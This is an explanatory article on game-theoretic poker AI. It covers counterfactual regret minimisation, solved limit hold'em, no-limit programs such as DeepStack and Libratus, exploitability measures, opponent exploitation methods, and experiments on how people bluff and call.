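The strongest poker programs rely on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method introduced by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A computer plays both sides of the game for many rounds and shifts each side towards the actions it should have taken more often. In every round, it does the following at each information set:

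1. It works out what each action would earn on average if the player took it there and both players otherwise kept to their current strategies.
2. It subtracts what the player's current mixture of actions earns there. The difference is the action's regret, which can be negative.
3. It multiplies the regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play allow the hand to get this far, as if the player were trying to reach this point. The word "counterfactual" refers to that assumption.
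4. It adds the result to a running total for the action.
5. For the next round, it gives each action a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely. This step is called regret matching.

At the end, the computer averages each player's strategies over all the rounds. A round counts for more at an information set if the player's own strategy in that round was more likely to reach it.

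In the one-bet game with a pot of 100 and a bet of 200, Ann bluffs with two thirds of her losing hands in equilibrium, and Bob calls a third of the time. For simplicity, we assume Ann always bets her winners, so each player has one decision to learn. If Bob calls with probability c, a bluff earns Ann 100 − 300c on average. She has a loser half the time, so bluffing earns her 50 − 150c per hand dealt. If Ann bluffs with probability x, calling earns Bob 150x − 100 per hand dealt. Checking a loser and folding both earn nothing.

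| Round | Ann bluffs | Bob calls | Worth of a bluff | Worth of a call | Ann's totals after the round (bluff, check) | Bob's totals after the round (call, fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −25 | −25 | −12.5, +12.5 | −12.5, +12.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +50 | −100 | +37.5, +12.5 | −112.5, +12.5 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0 | +50 | +12.5 | +50, −25 | −100, +12.5 |

In round 1, a bluff loses 25, checking earns nothing, and Ann's even mixture of the two loses 12.5. Her regret is −12.5 for bluffing and +12.5 for checking. Bob's regrets happen to match, at −12.5 for calling and +12.5 for folding. Only checking and folding now have positive total regret, so in round 2 Ann always checks and Bob always folds. A bluff would have won 50 in that round, so Ann's total regret rises to 37.5 for bluffing and stays at 12.5 for checking. In round 3 she therefore bluffs with probability 3/4.

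Ann keeps bluffing with every losing hand until Bob's total for calling has recovered. He starts to call in round 7, and by round 11 she has stopped bluffing. This is the cycle that makes fixed plans fail in this game. In round 20 Ann bluffs 51% of the time and Bob folds to every bet, which would be a terrible strategy in actual play. But averaged over the 20 rounds, Ann bluffs 43% of the time and Bob calls 32% of the time. The average strategies approach an equilibrium, but the final ones need not. Neller and Lanctot (2013) call this the most misunderstood point about the method in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*.

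Together, the two players' regrets show how close their average strategies are to equilibrium. After 20 rounds, Ann's best fixed plan would have earned her 6.4 more chips per deal than she actually made, and Bob's would have earned him 6.1 more. These average regrets add up to 12.5, as do the exploitabilities of the two average strategies, which are 11.6 for Ann's and 0.9 for Bob's.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average regrets add up to the same total as the exploitabilities of their average strategies. Playing one fixed plan against each of Bob's past strategies earns the same on average as playing it against their average. Ann's best fixed plan therefore earns the value of the game to her plus the exploitability of Bob's average strategy, and the same holds for Bob with the players swapped. Each player's average regret is this amount minus what the player actually won per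 deal. When the two regrets are added, the game values cancel and so do the winnings, which leaves the two exploitabilities. This gives the theorem that Zinkevich and colleagues use: if each player's average regret is below ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching away from their average strategy. A player who alternates seats and uses the average strategies loses less than ε a deal on average against any opponent.

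Some papers, such as *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), report the average of the two players' exploitabilities instead of the sum. In this example the average is 6.3 chips.

Two further results make the method practical for large games. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so the computer can work on each set independently instead of considering complete plans. Even Leduc poker, with 288 information sets, has more than 10⁸⁶ complete plans. They also proved an upper limit on average regret that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the limit. The limit is very loose for Ann's decision, at 158 chips after 20 rounds, when her actual regret is 6.4.

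### Limit hold'em, essentially solved

Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet and the number of raises. The two-player version is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, and it has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. In 1997 Koller and Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. In 2015 a team at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program that came within a thousandth of a big blind, per hand, of equilibrium play. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account.

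Treating equivalent suits alike cut the game to 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets. Storing a strategy and regrets for each would have taken 262 terabytes, but the team compressed the data to 11 terabytes. They ran the algorithm for 1,579 rounds on 4,800 processor cores, which took 68.5 days.

Bowling and colleagues used a variant called CFR+, which resets a negative total to zero after every round. An action that did badly early on can then return as soon as it becomes useful. In the example above, Bob's total for calling fell to −112.5 in round 2, and he didn't start calling until round 7. With the reset he would start in round 4. CFR+ also updates the two players in turn. Bowling and colleagues used the latest strategies instead of the averages, because they had found by experiment that the latest strategies converge too.

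*Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) discusses an error in the original proof for CFR+. The proof relied on the theorem linking regret to exploitability, which assumes that both players update together, but CFR+ updates them in turn. The result for Cepheus does not depend on the proof, because Bowling and colleagues calculated the best possible counter-strategy to the finished program and found that it wins 0.986 mbb per hand.

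Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that their strategy secures the game's value from the start of a hand, though not necessarily from every position that could arise after a mistake. They define "essentially" statistically, by imagining someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million hands, the player should win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus. But the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the lifetime total has a standard deviation of about 39,000, and the player would still have about a 6% chance of finishing behind. By their definition, a game is essentially solved if that chance is at least 5%, which corresponds to an average loss of at most about 1 mbb per hand.

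The computation also showed that the dealer has the advantage. Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb per hand on average as the dealer and loses at most 89.7 in the other seat, so the value of the game to the dealer lies between those two figures. The gap between them is the sum of Cepheus's exploitabilities in the two seats, about twice 0.986.

Its play agrees only partly with professional opinion. As the dealer, it almost never opens by calling the big blind, which most experts also advise against. When it is not the dealer, it folds to a raise less often than most people do.

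### Shrinking the no-limit game

Because bets in no-limit hold'em can be almost any size, the two-player version used in research has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for a computer to visit even once. For years the standard approach was to solve a smaller game, called an abstraction, and play its solution in the real one. Programs shrink the game by grouping similar hands and playing them identically, and by allowing only a few bet sizes.

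Zinkevich and colleagues had already sorted limit hold'em hands into ten groups per round by their chances of winning, which cut the game to 57 million information sets. After two billion rounds of CFR, the best counter-strategy within this smaller game won only about 2 mbb per hand. They warned that this figure did not cover opponents who make distinctions the grouping leaves out.

A strategy solved for only a few bet sizes can also be exploited with other sizes. Suppose Ann may bet any whole number of chips up to 200 into a pot of 100, but Bob has solved the one-bet game only for bets of 100 and 200. He calls the smaller bet half the time and the larger one a third of the time, and he treats any other bet as the nearer of the two. If Ann bets only 100 or 200, she can't average more than 83.3 chips a deal. But if she bets 149 with every winner, Bob rounds the bet down to 100 and calls half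 the time, so she averages 174.5 with her winners instead of 166.7. If she bets a single chip with every loser, he treats that as 100 too and folds half the time, so she averages 49.5 with her losers instead of nothing. Together the two bets earn her 112 a deal, so Bob's strategy, which has zero exploitability in the game he solved, is exploitable for about 29 chips a deal in the real one.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple opponent called local best response to look for such gaps, because nobody can compute the perfect counter-strategy in a game this large. Local best response has access to the program's probabilities. It starts by treating all of the program's possible hands as equally likely and updates these chances with Bayes' rule after each action. It then picks the action that would earn the most if nobody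 bet again.

Since this opponent plays a legal strategy, it can't win more than the perfect counter-strategy would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, subject to sampling error. Lisý and Bowling tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They also tested a program of their own, whose model of the game distinguishes every hand but includes only pot-sized and all-in bets. The figures are local best response's winnings in mbb per hand. In the last two columns, it only checked and called in the first two rounds of betting.

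| Program | Only folding and calling | Also pot-sized and all-in bets | Many bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Every hand, few bet sizes | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

At their worst, the competition programs lost more than four times as much as they would have lost by folding every hand. Most of their losses came from grouping cards. Their abstractions almost certainly included the bets in the third column, so they lost heavily even when they had little rounding of bet sizes to do. The program in the last row had the opposite weakness: it beat local best response until it faced bet sizes that its training had not included.

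That program also shows why a lower bound can mislead, because a strategy that beats local best response may still have weaknesses that a better opponent would find. When both players were limited to the program's bet sizes, the perfect counter-strategy won 90 mbb from it, while local best response lost 536.

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

A program can avoid rounding bets by calculating a new strategy for the current situation. But to keep its guarantee, it must do so without guessing which cards the opponent is likely to hold.

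The solution is to limit what the opponent can earn with each hand. In the one-bet game with a pot and bet of 100, Ann averages 150 with a winner and nothing with a loser at equilibrium. Suppose Bob forgets his strategy and remembers only these two numbers. He must call at most half the time to keep her winners from averaging more than 150, and at least half the time to keep her losers from averaging more than nothing. He therefore calls exactly half the time, without having to estimate how often she has a winner.

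In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm compared this approach, called safe subgame solving, with the version that relies on a guess. They used small forms of hold'em, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The program started with a strategy from an abstraction and solved the last round again in more detail when it got there. The figures are in mbb per hand.

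| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| abstraction only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| solves again from a guess about the opponent's hands | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| solves again with ceilings | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Solving from a guess gave the best result in one game but made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in another. Solving with ceilings reduced exploitability at least fourfold in every game. In a further test, the opponent could use a bet size missing from the abstraction. Rounding the bet to a size in the abstraction left the program exploitable by 1,465 mbb, and solving again after each such bet reduced that to 119 mbb.

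Brown and Sandholm's program for full no-limit hold'em, Libratus, follows a precomputed strategy in the first two rounds of betting and usually starts solving for a new one during play in the third. When it does, it limits how much the opponent can expect to win with each hand, using estimates from the precomputed strategy. Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the least exploitable strategy the program could have used in those parts of the game.

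DeepStack, the program built by Moravčík and colleagues, computes a new strategy at every decision instead of storing one for the whole game. Between decisions it keeps only the probability that it holds each hand, given its own actions so far, and an upper limit on how much the opponent can expect to win with each of their hands. In the early rounds it can't calculate to the end of the hand, so neural networks estimate what each hand will be worth later. The researchers trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations they had already solved.

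Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method's exploitability falls towards zero as the networks become more accurate and the program does more rounds of CFR. However, to act within five seconds, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not apply when it takes this shortcut. The version that played against people therefore had no proven limit on its losses.

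Looking only part of the way ahead also gives an opponent something to exploit. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes a method that lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. In a shortened form of no-limit hold'em, exploitability fell as the number of choices grew. With only one choice, which assumes that the opponent will stick to a known plan, the method did worse than a good rounding rule.

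### Two matches against professionals

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands and offered prizes to the best three, but only 11 players finished. Libratus played four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days in January 2017. The four shared $200,000, divided partly according to how well each of them did.

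| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Winnings (mbb per hand) | 492 ± 220 | 147 (P = 0.0002) |
| After adjusting for luck | 486 ± 40 | not reported |

The margins for DeepStack are 95% confidence intervals. The P-value for Libratus corresponds to an interval of roughly ± 80. The adjustment to DeepStack's results replaces the luck of the cards and of DeepStack's random choices with expected values, without favouring either side.

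DeepStack's larger margin does not make it the stronger program, because its opponents were very different and, as Brown and Sandholm point out, did not specialize in the two-player game. It won an estimated 394 mbb per hand against the 11 who finished, and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of the 11 lost 70 ± 119 mbb per hand, which is compatible with breaking even.

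Libratus beat four opponents who had more time to look for weaknesses. Each night it took bet sizes that they had used often and that were far from those in its abstraction, and it computed strategies for some of them. This let it close gaps in its strategy during the match without trying to exploit the players' errors.

### What a match shows and what a worst case shows

A match estimates how much a program wins from particular opponents playing as they did at the time. Exploitability is the most its strategy can lose on average to any opponent, including one who knows all its probabilities. A program can therefore win a match and still be highly exploitable.

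Limit hold'em is the best game for comparing the two measures because researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in it. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play two million hands against each of a series of older programs and measured the older programs' losses in mbb per hand.

| Program | Loss to the best counter-strategy | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
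| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than the previous year's Polaris, although it was almost twice as exploitable. An equilibrium player does not look for its opponent's weaknesses, so most of them cause the opponent no losses in such a match. Similarly, in no-limit hold'em, Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the 2016 competition but lost more to local best response.

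When Brown and Sandholm removed rare actions from Libratus's precomputed strategy, its result against the previous champion program went from a loss of 8 ± 15 mbb to a win of 18 ± 21. They note that removing such actions helps against opponents who do not adjust, but makes the program more predictable and so more exploitable.

Matches also need a great many hands to show which player is better. In 2015, professionals beat an earlier program, Claudico, by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands, but even a match of that length may not show which of two players is better when their skill clearly differs.

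The exploitability of Cepheus has been calculated, but nobody has measured that of DeepStack or Libratus in the full game. Local best response lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack under every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. DeepStack is therefore much harder to exploit with this tool than the competition programs are, but the tool also failed against a program with known weaknesses. The human matches provide further evidence, because professionals with money at stake looked for flaws, though without seeing the programs' probabilities. Together, these results make a large, easily found weakness unlikely.

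### Solvers and their guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still judge no-limit programs in much the same way. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) reports a neural network that learned two-player no-limit hold'em in four days, without grouping hands or fixing a list of bet sizes in advance. Its developers tested it with local best response and with matches against Slumbot. Murgoci and colleagues (2026) calculate exact exploitability only for Kuhn and Leduc poker. The bound for limit hold'em, below a thousandth of a big blind, remains the landmark result for a game that people play competitively.

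Commercial solvers let ordinary players run the same kind of calculation. The user typically enters the cards on the table, the pot, the stacks, a few bet sizes and a range for each player (how likely that player is to hold each hand). The program returns a near-equilibrium strategy for the rest of the hand and often an estimate of its exploitability.

*Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) overstates the case when it describes solver strategies as approximate equilibria that "guarantee long-term unexploitable play". As the paper explains, the proof that CFR converges covers finite two-player zero-sum games, and in practice solvers work on simplified versions of no-limit hold'em. A reported exploitability of half a chip in a pot of 100 therefore applies to the simplified game the user entered.

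Studying only a few bet sizes is one source of error, because a player must improvise against any other size. A program that distinguished every hand but was built with few bet sizes lost 2,403 mbb (about 2.4 big blinds) per hand when it faced unfamiliar sizes.

The ranges entered into a solver can matter as much. A user who enters a fixed range for the opponent is solving from a guess, as Brown and Sandholm's unsafe method does. An accurate guess can produce an excellent strategy. But an opponent who reaches the last round with more winning hands than the entered range contains can win more than the reported exploitability, because that figure excludes whatever the opponent gained by playing the earlier rounds differently.

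People also have to remember the solver's strategy. A player who rounds a 7% bluffing frequency down to zero faces the same tradeoff as Libratus without its rare actions. The simpler strategy may do just as well against opponents who don't notice the change, but worse against one who does. With three or more players in the hand, even an exact solution doesn't generally guarantee that a player won't lose on average.

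## What equilibrium play earns against imperfect opponents

An equilibrium strategy protects Bob against the toughest opponent he could face, but it wins less than he could against a weaker one. In the one-bet game with a pot and bet of 100, calling half the time wins him 25 chips a deal whether Ann never bluffs or always does. He could win 50 by always folding to her bets in the first case or always calling them in the second.

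Bob gives up less by playing his equilibrium strategy as Ann gets closer to equilibrium. If she bluffs with a share x of her losing hands, his best reply earns 50 × |x − 1/2| chips per deal more than his equilibrium strategy does. When she bluffs with 60% of them, the difference is 5 chips.

### Gains that Ann can take back

If Bob always folds or always calls, Ann can hold him to an average of zero by changing how often she bluffs. If she never bluffs and he folds to every bet, he gains 25 chips a deal over his safe result until she notices. She then bluffs with every losing hand, and he falls 25 chips a deal below his safe result until he notices. Because he never calls, he doesn't see the losing cards she bets with, and his only clue is that she now bets on every deal instead of half of them. Adjusting helps Bob only if the gains last longer than the losses that follow.

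Ann may even have been bluffing too rarely on purpose. While Bob calls half the time, her bluffs earn nothing on average, so she can give them up without losing anything, wait for him to start folding more often, and then bluff with every weak hand.

The professional player Phil Galfond argues that players should still adjust to imperfect opponents. In *Want to Win in Theory, or in Real Life?* (2024), he describes an $80 bluff into an $80 pot against someone who calls 90% of the time. An equilibrium strategy might well include this bluff. But it wins $80 one time in ten and loses $80 the other nine, an average loss of $64, so a player who knows how often the opponent calls has no reason to make it.

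A player doesn't need to be certain of an opponent's mistake to exploit it. Galfond imagines being 80% sure that an opponent calls 60% of the time, with a 20% chance that the opponent calls at the correct frequency. He would usually skip the bluff, which is right here because the overall chance of a call is 58% and the bluff loses $12.80 on average. Only the average estimate matters if the opponent doesn't adjust.

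Galfond also calls equilibrium play fragile, because an opponent who calls 1% too often makes it right to stop bluffing almost entirely. This argument is weaker because a large change in strategy can bring a tiny gain. In the one-bet game, if Bob calls 51% of the time, Ann gains half a chip a deal by never bluffing. If he expects this and folds to every bet, she loses 25 chips a deal by not bluffing, so one such deal cancels the gain from fifty of the others.

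How much to adjust therefore depends on who is likely to notice first. Galfond advises exploiting weaker players ruthlessly, defending against stronger ones and adjusting partway against equals. Against a strong professional who seems to bluff too much, he might call 85% of the time instead of 50% or 100%. In the one-bet game, that earns Bob 42.5 chips a deal if Ann always bluffs and 7.5 if she never does. Bob gets 70% of the possible gain for 70% of the risk, so his odds are no better than if he always called, but Ann is less likely to detect the change.

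In a Card Player discussion, the player Matthew Janda says that most of the money to be made from weak opponents comes from exploiting them, since nearly all hobbyists have significant weaknesses. Playing exploitatively does not always make a player exploitable, though another contributor says it does by definition. For example, when Ann bets half the amount she should, Bob can call with any probability from 2/3 to 1 without lowering his guarantee, so he can adjust to her habits within that range.

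### Trusting a model part of the time

Bob may have a good idea of how Ann plays without being sure of it. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes the restricted Nash response, a way for him to use that idea without relying on it completely.

1. Bob writes down his model of Ann's strategy.
2. He imagines a changed game in which, on each deal, Ann has to follow the model with probability p. Otherwise she may play however she likes.
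3. He cannot see which of the two is happening.
4. He finds an equilibrium of the changed game and plays his part of it in the real one.

If p is 0, he gets an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, he gets a best response to the model. In between, p controls how much he risks.

Kuhn's three-card game shows the effect. Suppose Bob acts second and thinks Ann is a nit, a player who bets and calls only with the 3. His best reply is to always bluff with the 1 when she checks and always fold the 2 when she bets. The table is calculated from the payoff formula for that game.

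| Weight on the model (p) | Bob bluffs with the 1 | Bob calls with the 2 | Bob's average if Ann is a nit | Bob's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +1/18 | +1/18 |
| between 1/2 and 3/4 | always | 1/3 | +5/18 | −3/18 |
| above 3/4 | always | never | +6/18 | −6/18 |

Extra bluffs gain Bob 4/18 of a chip if the model is right and lose him 4/18 if Ann is free to punish them, so they are worth making if he is more than 50% sure of the model. Refusing to call with the 2 gains only 1/18 and risks 3/18, so he needs to be more than 75% sure. If he makes only the extra bluffs (the middle row), he gives up a sixth of the possible winnings but halves his worst loss.

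The one-bet game has no such middle row. If Bob's model is that Ann never bluffs, he calls half the time for any p below 1/2 and always folds for any p above 1/2. He chooses only how often to call, so each chip he hopes to gain lowers his guarantee by exactly one chip.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy at least as safe as a restricted Nash response wins more from the model. When Ann is free, she replies in the way that hurts Bob most, so his average in the changed game is p times his winnings from the model plus 1 − p times his worst case. If another strategy were at least as safe and won more from the model, it would earn more in the changed game than his restricted Nash response, which then could not be part of an equilibrium.

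They tested the method on limit hold'em against seven older programs. For each, they built an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response, with p set so that the restricted Nash response was exploitable for about 100 mbb per hand within their simplified version of the game. They also included a near-equilibrium program. The table gives winnings in mbb per hand against five of the seven opponents.

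| Opponent | Best response to it | Restricted Nash response to it | Near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 |

A60, a failed experiment, loses almost three times as much to its best response as it would by folding every hand. The near-equilibrium program won only 93 mbb per hand from it, so playing safe meant winning over 2,000 mbb per hand less than the best response would.

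But best responses did badly against opponents they weren't built to beat. The one built for A60 lost between 305 and 701 mbb per hand to each of the other programs, and every best response built for a different opponent lost to A60, despite A60's severe weaknesses. Averaged over all eight programs, including the near-equilibrium one, the best responses earned between −148 and +3 mbb per hand. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 and did not lose to any of them. The restricted Nash responses averaged between 43 and 78, and four of the seven averaged more than the near-equilibrium program.

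Johanson and colleagues typically modeled an opponent by watching it for five million hands, usually while it played against a trivial strategy that called and raised equally often. No human player gets that much information, so these margins are closer to an upper limit than to what an adjusting player could expect at a table.

A program may not know which opponent it is facing, so Johanson and colleagues also built programs that chose among four ready-made counter-strategies based on their results during a 1,000-hand match. Against two competition programs not used to build the counter-strategies, the version with restricted Nash responses won more than the near-equilibrium program. The version with best responses did poorly.

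### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response can leave Bob with less than the value of the game. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out safe exploitation, which does not allow that. Jeary and Turrini describe its goal as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average.

Bob keeps a budget that starts at zero, so he begins with an equilibrium strategy. Whenever Ann makes a mistake that loses chips against sound play, he adds her average loss to the budget. On each deal, he considers only strategies whose worst case falls short of the value of the game by no more than his budget, and plays the one that earns the most against his model of her. He then updates the budget by comparing his expected result with the value of the game.

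In the one-bet game, Ann makes such a mistake when she checks a winner. The showdown reveals the mistake, which gives Bob 50 chips on average. Always folding risks at most 25 chips a deal, so he can then fold to every bet for two deals and, even if Ann bluffs, lose no more than her mistake gave him.

Bob has to count only his expected winnings. If he calls with 50% probability and happens to win a big pot by catching a bluff, Ann's play has not raised his expected winnings. A player who took more risks after every lucky win, without making up for it after unlucky losses, would earn less than the value of the game on average.

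Hidden cards make it harder for Bob to track how much he has gained from Ann's mistakes. When he folds, he doesn't learn whether she was bluffing, so to be safe he has to assume whichever is worse for him.

Safe exploitation wins nothing extra from opponents whose errors lose nothing against equilibrium play. If Ann bets every winner and bluffs with every loser, she never adds to Bob's budget, so he keeps winning 25 when he could win 50. He can never start exploiting the nit either, so he keeps winning 1/18 of a chip per deal from her. In rock-paper-scissors, every throw breaks even on average against a player who chooses uniformly at random, so that player never builds a budget and can never leave equilibrium, even against someone who always throws paper.

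This strictness is justified if the habit might be bait, since Ann loses nothing by setting bait of this kind. If the habit is real, the method fails to exploit it.

Safe exploitation also requires Bob to know the value of the game and an equilibrium strategy, and in full-size no-limit hold'em nobody knows either. Jeary and Turrini point out that researchers had applied it successfully only to small games, and they extend it to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) relaxes the requirement further, because a computed strategy for a large game is already somewhat exploitable, and requiring an adapted version never to fall below the value would be too strict. It requires only that adapting not make the strategy more exploitable.

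### Programs that adapt in 2025 and 2026

Several recent systems try to combine safe play with exploitation. Ganzfried (2025) judges in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. The newest results come from very small games or very weak opponents.

Murgoci and colleagues' program, AlphaExploitem, uses a neural network that takes in the current cards and bets and the record of all earlier hands against the current opponent. It learned by playing its own past versions and a set of deliberately flawed opponents. To measure how much the record helps, the researchers compared the trained program's results with and without access to it, in big blinds per hand.

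| Game and opponents | With the record | Record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, flawed opponents from training | +1.10 | +0.54 |
| Leduc, new flawed opponents | +1.16 | +0.52 |
| Kuhn, flawed opponents from training | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Kuhn, new flawed opponents | +0.10 | +0.03 |

About half the program's winnings in Leduc poker depend on remembering what the opponent did before, and it does as well against unfamiliar opponents as against familiar ones. But these opponents are crude. One raises 95% of the time and another folds 95% of the time whenever the rules allow it. All but one follow fixed probabilities, and that one switches between two styles every 50 hands, whatever the program does. No test included an opponent that noticed it was being exploited and responded.

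Murgoci and colleagues also matched the program against a computed equilibrium strategy in Leduc poker, where it fell just short of breaking even. They take this as evidence that exploiting opponents did not weaken its basic play. The evidence is limited, because an equilibrium opponent does not punish wrong frequencies. In the one-bet game, a player who never bluffs breaks even against equilibrium play but loses 25 chips a deal to an opponent who adapts. Measuring the program's exploitability during a match would be a better test.

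*CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, describes a system for two-player no-limit hold'em that uses a language model to estimate how weak the opponent is and how reliable that estimate is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The system multiplies the two numbers to get the weight for an exploitative strategy and gives the remaining weight to a more cautious one. If the opponent seems very weak (0.8) but the evidence is thin (0.5), the exploitative strategy gets a weight of 0.4.

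Li reports that a version of the new system with added calculations of winning chances won far more than Slumbot, a strong near-equilibrium program, from four simple opponents over 1,000 hands each. The margins are not credible as they stand. One opponent calls the 50 chips needed to match the big blind but folds to every other bet, so it can't lose more than 100 chips a hand. Slumbot won 80 from it, but the thesis lists 1,577 for the new system. The new system played in a local simulator and Slumbot played online, so their results may not use the same stakes.

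Li's system lost slightly to Slumbot itself, also over 1,000 hands, which is too few to mean much. Libratus's match with professionals had a margin of error of about 80 mbb over 120,000 hands. Over 1,000 hands, that margin would grow to almost 900 mbb, which is more than a player loses by folding every hand. Li acknowledges that the cautious half of the system is not a true equilibrium strategy.

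*Beyond Game Theory Optimal* promises a program that goes beyond equilibrium play to exploit opponents, but it scores its programs by how closely they agree with a stand-in for an equilibrium strategy on artificial hands. A high score on that test cannot show that a program wins more by departing from equilibrium.

### Do people play the equilibrium?

How much a player can gain by adjusting depends on how far opponents stray from equilibrium. The most detailed evidence comes from *Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013), which compared 34 students who had online poker experience with 42 who had none.

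Their game is a simplified version of two-player hold'em. The pack has one ace and three kings, and each player gets one card. One player, the small blind, must put in one chip, and the other, the big blind, must put in two. The small blind then either folds or bets by adding three chips. After a bet, the big blind either folds or adds two chips to call. An ace wins the pot, and two kings split it.

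Both players should always play an ace. In equilibrium, the small blind bluffs with half of their kings, and the big blind calls with three quarters of theirs. The small blind then wins an eighth of a chip per hand on average.

Each pair played up to 200 hands, swapping seats after every hand. Experienced players were paired only with each other. Everyone started with 100 chips, and each chip held at the end gave a 1 in 200 chance of winning $50. This made each chip worth 25 cents on average and removed any reason to play cautiously.

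| | Equilibrium | Experienced, first half | Experienced, second half | Novices, first half | Novices, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bets with a king | 50% | 65.5% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 65.3% |
| calls with a king | 75% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 77.0% |

The experienced players called at almost exactly the equilibrium rate but bluffed far too often. The novices began further from equilibrium. With practice, they had caught up with the experienced players by the second half, but neither group was playing the equilibrium strategy.

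Individual players also varied widely around the averages. In the first 100 hands, Van Essen and Wooders could reject the equilibrium bluffing rate for 18 of the 34 experienced players and 30 of the 42 novices. They could reject the equilibrium calling rate for 13 and 19, respectively. Chance alone would produce about two rejections in each group. Three novices bet every king they received, and four others called with every king.

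The extra bluffing lasted partly because it cost the bluffers nothing. When the big blind calls about three quarters of the time, a bluff breaks even, so a player who bluffs 66% of the time earns the same as one who bluffs 50% of the time.

An opponent could have exploited this excess bluffing by calling with every king. Given the game's payoffs, this would have cut the big blind's average loss to the experienced players from 0.125 to 0.086 of a chip per hand, a saving of about one cent. A small blind who bluffs 66% of the time bets 74% of all hands, compared with 62.5% at equilibrium. An opponent would need to see about 65 of these hands, or two thirds of the match, to distinguish this difference from chance at the 5% significance level.

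Van Essen and Wooders consider other explanations. A model in which players make random errors, with costlier errors less frequent, can produce a bluffing rate of up to about 60%, but it also predicts a calling rate below 75%. A dislike of calling and losing to the ace would explain the result, but it would have to be equivalent to losing another 15 cents each time, which they find implausible. Enjoyment of bluffing would not explain the result because, like the sponsor's payments to Ann for successful bluffs, it would make opponents call more often and leave the bluffing rate unchanged.

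Sixteen of the experienced players supplied records of their online play. Those who put money into more pots online also bluffed more in the experiment, so outside habits had some influence. The equilibrium bluffing rate is the same for everyone, so at most one of these different rates could have matched it.

Other experiments disagree about the direction of the error. Rapoport, Erev and colleagues (1997), in *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game*, had 30 pairs play games in which only one player held private information. The informed players bluffed too little and the others called too often, so excessive bluffing may not be a general tendency. Excessive calling is the more consistent finding, since the novices in Van Essen and Wooders's experiment also called too often.

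Professionals have not done reliably better when the game looked unfamiliar. Van Essen and Wooders describe an earlier study in which Spanish professional footballers reportedly played an abstract laboratory game exactly as equilibrium theory predicts. Levitt, List and Reiley could not reproduce the result with American professional footballers or professional poker players. Wooders also found that the Spanish players' frequencies were too close to the expected ones to have come from random choices.

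In all these experiments people played other people, so their mistakes could cancel or reinforce each other. Seale and Phelan (2009), in *Bluffing and betting behavior in a simplified poker game*, instead had 120 people play against a computer. The game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so nobody needed to randomise. For some people the computer played the equilibrium, and for others it used fictitious play, a learning rule that plays a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. The players did not adopt the equilibrium strategies.

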